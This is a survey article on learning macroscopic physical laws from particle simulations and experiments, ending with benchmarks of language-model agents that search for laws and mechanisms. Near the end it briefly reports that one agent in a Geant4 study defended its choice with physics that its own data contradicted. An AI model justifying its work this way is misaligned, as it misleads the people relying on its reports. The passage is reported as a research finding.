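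They simulated particles in 128 narrow boxes that covered only 10% of the space. When particles left a box, the program distributed them among nearby boxes by interpolating the flow across the gaps, which assumes that the density varies smoothly. A separate algorithm compared the arrangements of particles in the boxes and found that a single number, which corresponded one-to-one with the density, described them.

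The network learned ∂ρ/∂t from eight runs. Judging by the plots, it then predicted runs from new starting densities about as accurately as the particle simulation itself. The new densities came from the same family of random waves as the training ones, so this tests interpolation more than extrapolation. Arbabi and Kevrekidis also knew beforehand that a memoryless equation in the density existed.

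### Small patches of a large system

In *Scalable learning of macroscopic stochastic dynamics*, Mengyi Chen and colleagues worked on systems too large to simulate even once. An earlier method, from *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics from Partial Microscopic Observations* (2024), reduced the computation by calculating the forces on only some of the particles, but a magnet whose spins flip at random has no such forces.

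The new method first builds snapshots of a large system from a small one. For the Ising model, it turns each spin into a block of four identical spins, then briefly simulates overlapping patches to remove the blocky artefacts, and repeats this until the grid is large enough. Next it picks one patch of each snapshot at random and simulates only that patch for a short time. A network learns an equation for the averages z,

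dz = μ(z) dt + Σ(z)^½ dB,

where μ is the predictable drift, Σ sets the strength of the noise and dB is a random kick.

One patch has the right average drift but too much noise. If the system has K patches that change almost independently over a short time, the variance of their average is 1/K that of a single patch, so the training procedure corrects for this factor. Chen and colleagues tried various correction factors in a five-patch predator-prey model, and a factor of five gave the best predictions.

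The Ising model was a harder test because magnetization alone is not enough to predict its future. Chen and colleagues supplied the magnetization and the fraction of neighbouring spin pairs that point in opposite directions. They found two more variables with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a snapshot to a few numbers and the other reconstructs the snapshot from them. From simulations of 16 × 16 spins, they learned equations for grids of up to 64 × 64 near the critical temperature. They then calculated how the magnetization and other averages change with grid size.

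| Critical exponent | Learned equations | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| β/ν, for magnetization | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| γ/ν, for magnetic susceptibility | 1.670 | 1.75 |
| ν, for correlation length | 0.97 | 1 |

These errors of 3–5% are impressive because fluctuations near the critical point extend across the whole grid and nobody fitted the equations to the exponents. A short simulation of a patch can work near the critical point because each spin responds only to its nearest neighbours, but the enlarged snapshots must already contain the long-range patterns.

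Chen and colleagues also studied an alloy of niobium, molybdenum and tantalum, following six quantities that measure which atoms tend to be neighbours. They needed no extra variables for this alloy. From simulations of 1,024 atoms they learned an equation for 8,192 atoms. It predicted the strongest ordering at 800–900 K, in agreement with earlier microscopic simulations. They extended the method to 524,288 atoms, but could compare those results only with results for smaller systems. They warn that errors in the snapshots may accumulate over the many enlargements needed to reach billions of atoms.

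### Predicting without reconstructing

An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the microscopic state, which may not be what predicts the averages. Han, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Learning Macroscopic Dynamics Without Reconstructing Microscopic States*, give a simple example with two microscopic quantities, only one of which affects the macroscopic quantity. Suppose the network can keep only one number, and training weights reconstruction and prediction equally. If the irrelevant quantity has more than twice the variance of the relevant one, the network scores best by keeping the irrelevant one.

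Without the reconstruction requirement, a network can lower its error in predicting the next internal state by making all its internal states smaller. Shrinking them tenfold cuts the squared error a hundredfold, but the macroscopic predictions stay the same if a final layer multiplies by ten. MacroNet, the program that learned macrostates from pairs of observations, needed an extra term to prevent a similar collapse. Han and colleagues instead train in alternating stages. One stage adjusts the internal variables to match a target from a frozen copy of the network, so the variables and the target cannot shrink together. The next stage holds the variables fixed and fits their equation of motion.

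The table gives the error in the predicted average as a multiple of the spread in the training data. Joint training fits the variables and their equation at the same time, without safeguards against collapse.

| System | Predicted quantities | Han and colleagues | Best alternative | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic on a grid of 10,000 sites | Fractions susceptible, infected and recovered | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
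| Two kinds of particles mixing | Size and number of clusters | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Polymer stretching in a flow | Length | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The new method clearly beats the best alternative only for the polymer. In the other two cases, the gap is comparable to the variation between training runs. For the mixing particles, the best alternative was a method based on reconstruction, so reconstruction is not always harmful. The polymer input was an image that blurred the positions of the beads and did not show their order along the chain. Some starting shapes uncoil much later than others, and only the new method predicted the delay.

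For the epidemic, Han and colleagues also compared the learned equation with two closures derived by hand. One used the same mean-field assumption as for the crowded walkers, and the other also tracked pairs of neighbouring sites. Both predicted an infection peak that was too early and too high, whereas the learned equation followed the simulation closely. In all three systems, Han and colleagues chose the quantities to predict themselves. Their proof that training converges covers only linear systems, and only when training starts close to a correct solution.

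### Extra variables for the polymer fluid

Ge and Lei simulated polymers of seven beads joined by springs of limited length, in two shapes: a chain and a star with three arms. Because FENE-P follows only the end-to-end stretch of the molecules, they let a network look for additional variables. Each variable cᵢ is an average over molecules,

cᵢ = ⟨hᵢhᵢᵀ⟩, with hᵢ = gᵢ × (a weighted sum of the bonds),

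where a network computes the factor gᵢ from the molecule's shape. For comparison with FENE-P, Ge and Lei fixed c₁ as the end-to-end stretch. The network learned c₂ and c₃.

Each cᵢ has an explicit microscopic definition, so its rate of change follows from the beads' equation of motion. The network is therefore trained on separate snapshots of molecules, without estimating rates from noisy time series. Training adjusts the variables and the macroscopic equations together until the stress, the relaxation and the effect of the flow match the values calculated from the microscopic law. This is closer to deriving a macroscopic law from a microscopic theory than fitting trajectories is, although the match is numerical.

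The equations also have a fixed form that prevents them from creating energy. Writing c for all the variables together, the learned part is an entropy s(c) and a friction matrix M(c), and without flow

dc/dt = M ∂s/∂c.

The entropy then changes at the rate (∂s/∂c)·M·(∂s/∂c), which can't be negative because the network's design keeps M positive. The polymer stress comes from the same entropy function, so any elastic energy the polymers gain comes from the liquid. Without an outside force, the total free energy can't increase.

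Ge and Lei tested the equations on a simulation of 108,000 molecules, pushing the liquid in opposite directions in the two halves of the box until time 800. With three variables, the learned model predicted velocity and stress that agreed well with the simulation for both chain and star molecules. FENE-P could not reproduce the difference between the two shapes, and a learned model with c₁ alone also deviated visibly from the simulation. The learned entropy showed that chains store more elastic energy than stars in this flow. The paper shows the agreement in plots but gives no percentage errors.

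They then kept pushing until time 2,000, which stretched the molecules beyond the range the training data covered well. Four models with the same three variables gave very different results.

| Energy structure built in | Fitted to | Result of the long run |
|---|---|---|
| No | Trajectories | Unstable early |
| No | Microscopic law | Unstable later |
| Yes | Trajectories | Stable but inaccurate |
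| Yes | Microscopic law | Stable and close to the simulation |

This is the best evidence among these studies that built-in physics helps outside the training data. But the two models fitted to trajectories also had to use a standard formula for how the flow stretches and turns the polymers, and that formula may cause part of their inaccuracy.

In a flow that pulled the molecules apart, the model fitted to the microscopic law without the energy structure also failed, because its c₁ became negative along at least one direction. A variable of the form ⟨hhᵀ⟩ can't do this, just as a variance can't be negative. The full model avoids the problem because its entropy contains a term that falls without limit as any cᵢ gets close to violating this condition. A version with random noise also reproduced the sudden uncoiling of chains as the flow gets stronger, including the peak in their fluctuations.

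### What people supplied and what the networks found

All these methods have some symmetry built in. Arbabi and Kevrekidis applied the same function at every point in space. For the mixing particles, Han and colleagues used a network whose output does not depend on the order in which the particles are listed. Ge and Lei ensured that if the whole fluid is rotated, the predicted stress rotates with it.

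The studies treated conservation laws less consistently. In Arbabi and Kevrekidis's simulation, no particles appear or disappear, but their network predicts the density's rate of change directly, so the total isn't guaranteed to stay constant. A network that predicted the flux between neighbouring points would conserve the total automatically. In Ge and Lei's equations, by contrast, the stress enters as a divergence, so the polymers can only move momentum from one place to another.

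In most cases, researchers built dissipation into the equations. Ge and Lei did this, as did Chen and colleagues, who imposed a form with friction and a potential on the equations for their alloy but used unrestricted networks for the Ising model.

Within these limits, the networks found closure variables and the functions that govern them. The two extra variables in the Ising model have no known physical meaning. Those in the polymer fluid are averages of a definite microscopic quantity, but computing that quantity requires a network with three hidden layers of 100 units each. The entropy and friction are also networks, so nobody can read from them how the stress depends on the molecule's length or the stiffness of its springs. Ge and Lei generated separate training data for chains of 7 and 15 beads, so they have an accurate law for each fluid but not yet one for polymer fluids in general.

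## Discovering written equations from particle data

A written equation is easier to read, compare with theory, and reuse than Ge and Lei's networks. The most common way to get one from data is sparse regression, which picks a few terms from a library of candidates.

### Sparse regression, step by step

Lou and colleagues trace the method to SINDy, a 2016 algorithm for equations without spatial derivatives. A year later, PDE-FIND extended it to equations with spatial derivatives. The random walkers described earlier take a step of 1 micrometre (μm) every millisecond, so D = 500 μm²/s.

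1. Average the particles. Count the walkers in narrow bins along the line at regular times to get the density p(x,t).
2. Compute the derivatives ∂p/∂t, ∂p/∂x and ∂²p/∂x² at each sampled place and time. With bins a distance h apart, the second derivative is roughly [p(x+h) − 2p(x) + p(x−h)]/h².
3. Build the library. This is a table Θ with a row for each sample and a column for each candidate term, here p, ∂p/∂x, ∂²p/∂x² and p ∂p/∂x.
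4. Solve ∂p/∂t = Θξ for the four weights in ξ. Least squares finds the weights with the smallest total squared error, but it usually gives every term some weight. The program therefore sets the small weights to zero, fits the rest again and repeats until nothing changes.
5. Simulate the resulting equation and compare it with the data, preferably data that played no part in the fit.

Suppose the walkers have a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 100 μm, and the density p at the centre is falling by 5% a second. Either a decay term, −0.05p, or diffusion at 500 μm²/s would explain this. But 100 μm from the centre, where the distribution has zero curvature, the density isn't changing even though there are still many walkers. That rules out decay, and with perfect data the fit would include only diffusion.

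Real data are noisy, and differentiating amplifies the noise. Suppose the bins are 20 μm apart and cover 300 μm on either side of the centre, and each density has a random error of 1% of the peak, which is the sampling error at the peak when that bin holds 10,000 walkers. The error in ∂p/∂x is about 6% of that derivative's largest value, but the error in ∂²p/∂x² is 61% of its largest value. Halving the bin width multiplies the second error by four, and by more in practice because each bin then holds fewer walkers.

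Least squares gives a noisy column too little weight. The density p, which has far less noise and is high where the curvature is most negative, then takes over part of its role. If the errors in ∂p/∂t are independent of the others, repeating this measurement many times and fitting all the data leads to

∂p/∂t = −0.018p + 140 ∂²p/∂x².

The walkers in this equation diffuse at little more than a quarter of the true rate, and 1.8% of them vanish every second. Setting small weights to zero doesn't help, because the two terms contribute about equally. A researcher who knows that walkers never vanish can remove p from the library, but the fitted diffusion coefficient is then about 190, still far below 500.

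There are better remedies. One is to fit smooth functions to the density and differentiate those. Another, the weak form, multiplies the equation by a chosen smooth function φ that falls to zero at the edges of a small region, then integrates by parts:

∫ φ ∂²p/∂x² dx = ∫ p ∂²φ/∂x² dx.

The derivatives now act on φ, which has no noise, and the integral averages out much of the error in p. *Ensemble-SINDy* combined the weak form with many fits to different parts of the library, and made fewer mistakes on five kinds of known equation. *Physics-informed learning of governing equations from scarce data* used a neural network as the smooth function. It recovered the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, which describes light in optical fibres, from 40 candidate terms and data with 10% noise. The error in the coefficients was about 0.08%.

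### Formulas without a list of terms

Free-form symbolic regression builds formulas from symbols and operations instead of choosing from predefined terms. The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of operations. Three symbols and the four operations of arithmetic can be combined into about 31 million formulas with five operations and 3×10¹⁵ with ten, although many are equivalent.

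PySR, a widely used program, searches for formulas by imitating evolution. It keeps a population of formulas, randomly changes parts of them, swaps pieces between them and favours those that are short and accurate. AI Feynman, by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, first tries to simplify the problem. For example, if a network fitted to the data shows that the answer depends only on x − y, a single variable can replace x and y. AI Feynman recovered 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, as *NOVA* (2026) recounts. *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) argues that searching for a complicated law in one step is still impractical, and proposes building it up in stages.

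A free-form search can also find the right function in a form that nobody would want. In a test from *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), the correct dependence on a quantity γ was 1/(γ − 1). PySR returned, with the numbers rounded,

1/{[γ/(γ − 1.053)]^(4.2×10⁻⁸) × [γ − √cos(γ − γ)]}.

The first bracket is almost exactly 1 because its exponent is so small, and cos(γ − γ) is 1, so the formula is numerically correct. A person can simplify it in a minute, but only after noticing that the small exponent has no physical meaning.

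Both programs were mainly designed for algebraic formulas. To find a differential equation, they need estimates of the derivatives, and the noise problem returns.

### Equations for a crowd of swimmers

The most thorough attempt to learn a written macroscopic equation from particle data is *Learning hydrodynamic equations for active matter from particle simulations and experiments* (Supekar, Song and colleagues, 2021; published in PNAS in 2023). Active matter consists of units that propel themselves, such as bacteria or fish. Supekar and colleagues simulated 12,000 particles, whose macroscopic equations were previously unknown, in a square 100 times as wide as the distance over which particles influence each other. Each particle moves forward at its own speed, turns steadily to the left at its own rate, tends to align with its neighbours and also turns slightly at random. From a disordered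 start, the particles form long-lived vortices.

To get smooth fields, the researchers blurred each particle over about 5 units, which is wider than the interaction distance but narrower than the space between vortices. The two fields were the density ρ and the polarization P, which is the sum of the particles' directions in each area. The researchers then wrote both fields as sums of waves in space and polynomials in time, dropped the most rapidly varying parts and differentiated the rest exactly.

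The researchers used prior knowledge to choose the library of candidate terms. The number of particles stays constant, so every term for the density had to describe a flow from one place to another. For the polarization they listed 19 terms, including some that distinguish left from right. They fixed the weight of the random-turning term at its known value, because its effect takes about 100 time units to appear and the data covered only 360.

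The program tried 40 thresholds for removing small weights. At each threshold it fitted 200 random halves of the data and kept the terms that survived in more than 60% of the fits. This produced a series of equations of increasing length, which the researchers then simulated. For the density, the shortest was enough:

∂ρ/∂t = −0.99 ∇·P.

Theory gives −1.00, the negative of the mean speed. The equation for the polarization was harder to find. The shortest version had three terms, and neither it nor the next six produced stable vortices. The first to succeed had 14 of the 19 candidate terms, so it is hardly sparse. The training data ended at time 400, but the vortices this equation produced still resembled those of the particles in number, size and density at time 1,250.

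Supekar and colleagues compared the learned equation with one derived by hand. The table shows some of the terms in ∂P/∂t, where P⊥ is P rotated by 90 degrees.

| Term | Main effect | Derived by hand | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| P⊥ | Turns the local direction of motion | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| ∇ρ | Drives particles out of crowded areas | −0.57 | −0.60 |
| ρP | Aligns neighbours | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| (P·∇)P | Carries the polarization along | −0.0017 | −0.463 |
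| ∇²P | Smooths if positive, sharpens if negative | 0.012 | −0.155 |
| ∇²∇²P | Damps short waves if negative | Absent | −0.483 |

The first two terms follow from the motion of single particles, and the two methods roughly agree on them. The others depend on interactions or on finer spatial detail, and their learned weights can be hundreds of times larger or have the opposite sign.

Three approximations in the hand derivation matter most for these terms. It treats neighbouring particles as uncorrelated, and it gives all particles the same speed and turning rate. It also needs a closure, because the equation for P contains another average, which measures how strongly particles line up along an axis regardless of which way they face. This average is usually assumed to adjust instantly. Supekar and colleagues attribute the differences to these approximations, since the data include the correlations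 and the variety among particles. For example, the learned equation contains a small extra term that slows rotation in dense areas, which they think arises because most particles turn more slowly than the average.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show how much each approximation contributes. The individual weights also depend on which other terms are present. For example, the weight of P⊥ ranged from 0.41 to 0.48 among the nine shortest equations. Groups of terms may be more meaningful. On their own, the last two terms in the table most strongly amplify waves about 16 units long, which is close to the typical distance between vortices of about 17 units.

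### Rolling beads and schooling fish

Supekar and colleagues next used a video from an earlier experiment by Delphine Geyer, Alexandre Morin and Denis Bartolo. It shows about 2,200 colloids, beads 4.8 μm across, which roll along a channel in an electric field. From 1.4 seconds of video they learned

∂ρ/∂t = −0.95 ∇·(ρv),

∂v/∂t = (2.28 + 8.36ρ − 2.19|v|²)v − 1.62∇ρ − 0.67(v·∇)v,

where v is the velocity in millimetres per second and ρ is the fraction of the surface that the beads cover.

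The beads roll steadily when the bracket is zero, so their speed should be √[(2.28 + 8.36ρ)/2.19]. At the density in the video, ρ = 0.11, this gives 1.21 mm/s, and the measured speed was 1.20 mm/s. The formula also matched speeds measured at other densities, which the fit had not used. When the researchers simulated the equations in a square box, they got a vortex crossed by density shock waves, much like one that experimenters had photographed.

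These are real tests outside the training data, but the form of the equation was not new. John Toner and Yuhai Tu had proposed equations of this type for flocks in 1995, and the original experimenters had already fitted a simplified version. The two fits agree on the last term but agree less well on the ∇ρ term, where the earlier fit gave a coefficient of −5.0 ± 2.0.

The data also determine some combinations of weights better than the individual weights. With less temporal smoothing, the three numbers in the bracket fell by 20–27%, but the predicted speed at ρ = 0.11 was still 1.21 mm/s.

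The last example was a recording of about 1,024 sunbleak, a small fish, in a shallow tank. A rotating pattern projected on the floor made them swim anticlockwise. The researchers added a turning term to the library to represent the pattern, and learned a seven-term equation for the velocity. When they simulated the equation from a random start, the simulation settled into an anticlockwise vortex. This is weaker evidence, because they had supplied the turning term to capture the rotation and compared the simulation only with the recording used to learn the equation.

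### Has anyone found a new law this way?

The equation for the simulated swimmers was new, but it describes an invented system and was tested mainly on a later stage of the same simulation. A stronger candidate comes from an experiment on dusty plasma, an ionized gas with small charged particles floating in it.

In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) tracked 9 to 18 plastic spheres at a time in an argon plasma. They trained three neural networks together, one each for the force between pairs of spheres, the force from the surroundings and the drag of the gas. On test data, the networks accounted for over 99% of the variation in acceleration. Because errors in the separate forces could cancel out in the total, the researchers also calculated each sphere's mass in two ways, from the drag and from the pair forces, and the two values agreed.

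The learned forces contradicted two common assumptions. The screening length, the distance over which the plasma hides a particle's charge, varied almost threefold between pairs and was greater for larger spheres, although it is usually assumed to depend only on the plasma. Charge rose as a power of mass, with a fitted exponent that was between 0.30 and 0.80 and increased with gas pressure. The expected exponent is ⅓, because spheres at the same voltage should hold charge in proportion to their diameter, and so to the cube root of their mass. With an exponent of 0.8, a sphere with eight times the mass has 5.3 times the charge, rather than twice. When Yu and colleagues applied the method to simulated particles that obeyed the cube-root rule, it recovered the rule, so the deviation is probably real, but they have no theory that explains it.

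PNAS published the study in 2025 and later gave it the Cozzarelli Prize. Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) calls it one of relatively few cases in which AI discovered new physical laws. The result is new and well checked, but it corrects the microscopic theory of forces between individual particles. Researchers would still have to average over many particles to learn how a dusty plasma flows or conducts heat.

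Closures written as equations are closer to macroscopic laws. Lou and colleagues describe one by Laure Zanna and Thomas Bolton for ocean eddies too small for a climate model's grid. It expresses the momentum carried by the eddies in terms of the larger currents that the model resolves. Arthur Grundner and colleagues used symbolic regression with physical constraints to find a formula for cloud cover. Other groups have found algebraic formulas for the Reynolds stress in turbulence. Modellers can inspect such formulas and add them to existing programs. However, the formulas complete equations that people already had, and typically come from finer simulations of the same fluid, not from its molecules.

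Some researchers report entirely new macroscopic equations. Lou and colleagues cite one for viscous gravity currents, in which a thick liquid spreads under its own weight. It reportedly predicts the spreading better than the equations derived from theory. Researchers also report two new equations for breaking waves. *Discovering Boundary Equations for Wave Breaking using Machine Learning* (2024) presents an equation for the water surface that still works as the wave breaks. Machine learning found the equation from simulated waves, and experts then worked out what each term meant.

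Xu, Chen and colleagues found the other wave equation in 2025, using measurements of real waves close to breaking. *Generative discovery of partial differential equations by learning from math handbooks* describes their program, EqGPT, which learns from handbooks how equations are usually put together and then proposes new ones. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) presents this as a step from benchmarks to real discovery. It certainly is, but an equation that fits one set of waves still has to predict others.

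No macroscopic equation from 2026 seems to have been both new and successful in an independent test. Published equations can do poorly in such tests. In traffic research, *NOVA* refitted the parameters of an earlier equation for drivers' acceleration to new data and found that it explained less than 2% of the variation.

### Is the answer already in the library?

*Can machine learning learn new physics?* (Smith, 2020) describes a 2020 workshop on whether machine learning can learn new physics or people have to put it in by hand. The workshop's organizer, Ilya Nemenman, later co-wrote the dusty plasma study. Sparse regression looks like a clear case of putting physics in by hand, because the program can return only a weighted sum of terms from a preset library. Lou and colleagues accept that no library is guaranteed to contain all the right terms.

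The walkers show how much depends on the list. If they prefer one direction and can't share a site, the density follows

∂p/∂t = −v ∂p/∂x + 2v p ∂p/∂x + D ∂²p/∂x²,

where p is now the fraction of sites that are occupied. All three terms happen to be in the four-term library above. But walkers that tend to keep their direction obey the telegraph equation, whose second time derivative the library lacks. The fit will then probably return ordinary diffusion with the wrong coefficient. The apparent D, half the rate at which the squared width of the crowd grows, is only 18% of its final value after a tenth of the average time between reversals, and 86% after the whole of it.

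This failure is easy to detect if someone looks for it, because data from different times give different values of D, and a simulation using any one of these values will drift away from the walker data. The objection is weaker against researchers who test their equations under new conditions.

Listing the possible terms does not determine the equation. Supekar and colleagues' 18 free terms for the polarization allow 262,144 combinations, before any weights are chosen. Symmetry and conservation laws also make the list less arbitrary, and theorists use the same rules when they write such equations by hand. The program selects terms from the list and calculates their weights, and the results can be surprising, as the reversed sign of ∇²P was.

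Free-form search removes the fixed list, and some methods let the list grow during the search. But Lou and colleagues point out that a larger search space contains more equations that fit the same data equally well. Yu and colleagues instead fixed the structure, with forces that act between pairs of particles and drag proportional to velocity. They let networks learn how the forces depend on distance, height and particle size, and the unexpected results came from these learned relationships.

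None of these replies helps if the variables are wrong. Ge and Lei object that most methods start from variables chosen in advance and assume that a closed equation exists for them, which may be false. Supekar and colleagues could use only ρ and P because theory suggested that the other averages relax quickly.

A fit also gives a coefficient's value without the formula that a derivation would provide. Data from one set of walkers yield D = 500 μm²/s, but not D = a²/2τ. To find that formula, a researcher would have to repeat the fit for different step lengths and times, then look for a pattern in the results. For the swimmers, the derivation by hand gives the weight of P⊥ as the average of speed times turning rate, divided by the average speed. This formula's estimate was somewhat off, but the formula applies to any mixture of particles, whereas the learned value of 0.44 applies only to the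 mixture that Supekar and colleagues simulated.

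## Can AI agents find laws and the mechanisms behind them?

A language-model agent can attempt the whole search for a formula such as D = a²/2τ, including choosing which walkers to simulate. It writes and runs a program, then uses the output to decide what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of rounds.

### How an agent searches for a formula

Earlier systems used language models only to suggest formulas within a symbolic regression program. *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2026) gives the model control of the whole search. The agent writes code to analyse the data, proposes an equation and codes it, submits it for scoring, and uses the result to revise the equation.

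1. The agent simulates walkers with several step lengths and times, and fits D for each. Steps of 1 μm every millisecond give 500 μm²/s. Doubling a gives 2,000, and doubling τ gives 250.
2. It plots log D against log a and finds a slope of 2. Against log τ the slope is −1, so it proposes D = ca²/τ.
3. A fit to all the runs gives c = 0.5.
4. It tries a new case. For steps of 3 μm every 5 milliseconds the formula predicts 900 μm²/s.
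5. If the prediction fails, perhaps because these walkers tend to keep their direction, the agent looks for a missing variable and starts again.

The result would still be a fit to data. The formula can be derived without data from the rule for a single step, using a Taylor expansion. In most tests, agents infer a law from observations or a hidden cause from a law, which is the reverse of deducing a macroscopic law from known parts.

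Such tests are still informative, because an agent can check a proposed cause only by working out what observations it would produce. This is a small version of the forward problem, with a handful of hidden quantities instead of 10²⁰ atoms. But the tests provide little evidence about whether an agent could choose the right limit or justify a closure.

### How much is memory?

An agent that returns a famous formula may simply have remembered it. *LLM-SRBench*, a 2025 set of 239 problems, responds to this weakness in earlier tests. One part of it, LSR-Transform, solves known formulas for a different variable. Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², would become r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). But a model given the words "force", "mass" and "distance" can still recall the original and rearrange it in one line.

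机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes SRHarness, a system from a group at Tsinghua University. SRHarness gives a language model ready-made tools for analysis and fitting, keeps a lasting record of candidate formulas and their scores, and controls when the search continues, branches or restarts. With the inexpensive model DeepSeek-v4-flash, it recovered 93.7% of the LSR-Transform formulas. To test how much the scientific background and the meanings of the variables matter, the researchers removed them, and the system recovered 73.0%.

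LSR-Transform has 111 problems, so these figures correspond to 104 and 81 formulas. The difference of 23 doesn't measure the effect of memory exactly, because an agent can also infer from the names which quantities share units and which can't be negative. A physicist looking for a new law would know these things too. Removing the names also doesn't prevent all recall, because a model may recognise a familiar curve from the numbers alone. The lower score is still the better guide to how an agent would do on an unknown law, since there would be no formula to recall.

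SR-Scientist dropped by a similar amount, from 62.2% to 39.6%. On the anonymised test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored only 20.7% with the same DeepSeek model, but 68.5% with GPT-5.5. Giving the weaker model a good set of tools therefore helped about as much as switching to a stronger model. In further comparisons, giving the model only a tool for running code instead of the ready-made tools cut recovery from 79.3% to 67.6%. The full system's score varied between 73% and 79% across these experiments, so differences of a few points mean little.

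Two other papers separate recall from inference in different ways. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) asks a language model to propose terms from the same kind of data summary, with either the original variable names or anonymous ones. *NewtonBench* (2025) goes further by changing the laws themselves. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance, so an agent that recalled Newton's formula would be wrong. The benchmark has 324 such tasks in 12 areas of physics, and agents have to run experiments on simulated systems to solve them. Its evaluation of 11 language models found a real but fragile ability to discover laws.

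### From a law to its mechanism

A formula can describe a phenomenon correctly without explaining its cause. Johannes Kepler described how the planets move, and Isaac Newton later explained their motion by a force. The same Tsinghua group built MechBench to test these two abilities separately. They altered 16 kinds of known mechanism from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science so that textbook answers would be wrong, then eliminated the internal variables to generate the observations. The agent sees only those observations and some scientific background, and has to recover both the law and the mechanism.

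The researchers score a mechanism by checking what it implies about an internal quantity that the law alone does not determine. But different mechanisms can produce the same measurements. Walkers that step 1 μm every millisecond and walkers that step 2 μm every 4 milliseconds both give D = 500 μm²/s, so measuring the density over millimetres cannot reveal the step length. The researchers looked for competing mechanisms of this kind and excluded the problems where they found them, but they may have missed some.

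*Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* argues that this ambiguity is usual in the data where machine learning does best, which has very many variables that only indirectly reflect the causes. In such data, many incompatible mechanisms fit the observations equally well. The paper argues that language models are especially hazardous because they tend to collapse large sets of equivalent explanations.

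MechBench has 512 problems, 80 of which form a core set for detailed analysis. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 35.0% of the core laws but only 13.75% of the mechanisms. In a later run, GPT-6 Astra recovered 72.5% of the laws and 47.5% of the mechanisms. The number of problems with each combination of results can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Result on the 80 core problems | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
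|---|---|---|
| Law and mechanism recovered | 10 | 33 |
| Law only | 18 | 25 |
| Mechanism only | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | 51 | 17 |

The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding both laws and mechanisms. When GPT-5.6 Sol found the law, it also found the mechanism in 36% of cases, compared with 57% for GPT-6 Astra. The gap between how often the models found laws and how often they found mechanisms grew slightly, from 21 to 25 percentage points, which on its own could suggest that the newer model got better mainly at fitting.

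When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct law, its mechanism recovery on the core set rose to 45.0%. Much of its original failure therefore came from not having the law. The remaining failures reflect a separate difficulty, since the model still missed more than half of the mechanisms when it had the law.

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) also scores prediction and mechanism separately, in invented universes, but uses "mechanism" in a weaker sense. An agent gets credit for the mechanism if its reported law has the right functional form, after the checker converts algebraically equivalent formulas to a common form. An accurate prediction from the wrong form counts as a "predictive alternative". In MechBench, the right form would count only as finding the law, so "mechanism recovery" scores from different benchmarks are not comparable.

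The same split appears outside these benchmarks. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, coding agents tried to rediscover a known quantity for identifying particles, using Geant4, a program that simulates particles passing through matter. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model, and 4 of 8 runs with two other models, the agent reached a plausible result through faulty reasoning that failed when conditions changed. When given partly misleading advice, all five agents tested rejected the false part based on the evidence, but one defended its choice with physics that its own data contradicted.

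### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can make nearly perfect predictions without learning the mechanism. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the paths accurately. But when they adapted it to predict the force on a planet, the forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law, and symbolic regression on them gave a formula that made no physical sense.

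The task partly explains this. A planet orbiting one star follows an ellipse, and a few past positions are enough to determine the ellipse and the planet's speed along it. A network can therefore predict the next position by continuing the curve. Its training does not reward it for representing a force that depends on mass and distance, although the same force would also explain why an apple falls.

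Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call the orbit result the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They conclude that researchers can't rely on extracting a mechanism from a trained network, because the network may never have formed one. They propose organising learning around reusable mechanisms from the start, but this is still mostly a research programme.

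The experiment is good evidence about what training on orbits alone produces, but weaker evidence about agents, which start with a lot of physics knowledge and can fit a force law explicitly. An agent could test for an inverse-square force with a few lines of code, which Vafa's network could not do.

### Unsolved problems from working scientists

Benchmarks with invented or altered laws leave out much of what makes research hard, such as deciding what needs explaining. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 tasks developed with scientists from recent, partly solved problems. Each starts from an observation that challenged experts' understanding and includes a simulator or another system for experiments. In one geophysics task, the agent looks for a law of how Antarctic ice flows, and a good answer should explain why ice deforms differently under compression and extension.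 In several neuroscience tasks, the agent can work from the parts to the whole, experimenting on simulated neurons to explain how a worm moves.

The agents had four hours, one graphics processor and up to 1,000 rounds of work per task. They could search the web, but not for the original research. Geng and colleagues measured how well each proposed mechanism predicted new data and whether it could be used to answer questions the experts considered important (306 in all). Two language models judged these answers and checked whether each mechanism violated basic scientific constraints.

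| | Predictive accuracy | Insight score | Tasks with a violated constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

In these results, the best agents score slightly below human scientists at prediction, although according to the paper's abstract, agents surpass them. The difference in insight is much larger. Claude Opus 4.8 and two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3, also scored below 30% on insight.

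The comparison favours the humans on insight for two reasons. The human row represents the progress that scientists had made on each problem so far, without the agents' four-hour limit. Many of the questions also came from insights that scientists had already reached, and an agent got no credit for a different insight that the experts had not listed. However, the time limit also applied to prediction, where the agents nearly caught up.

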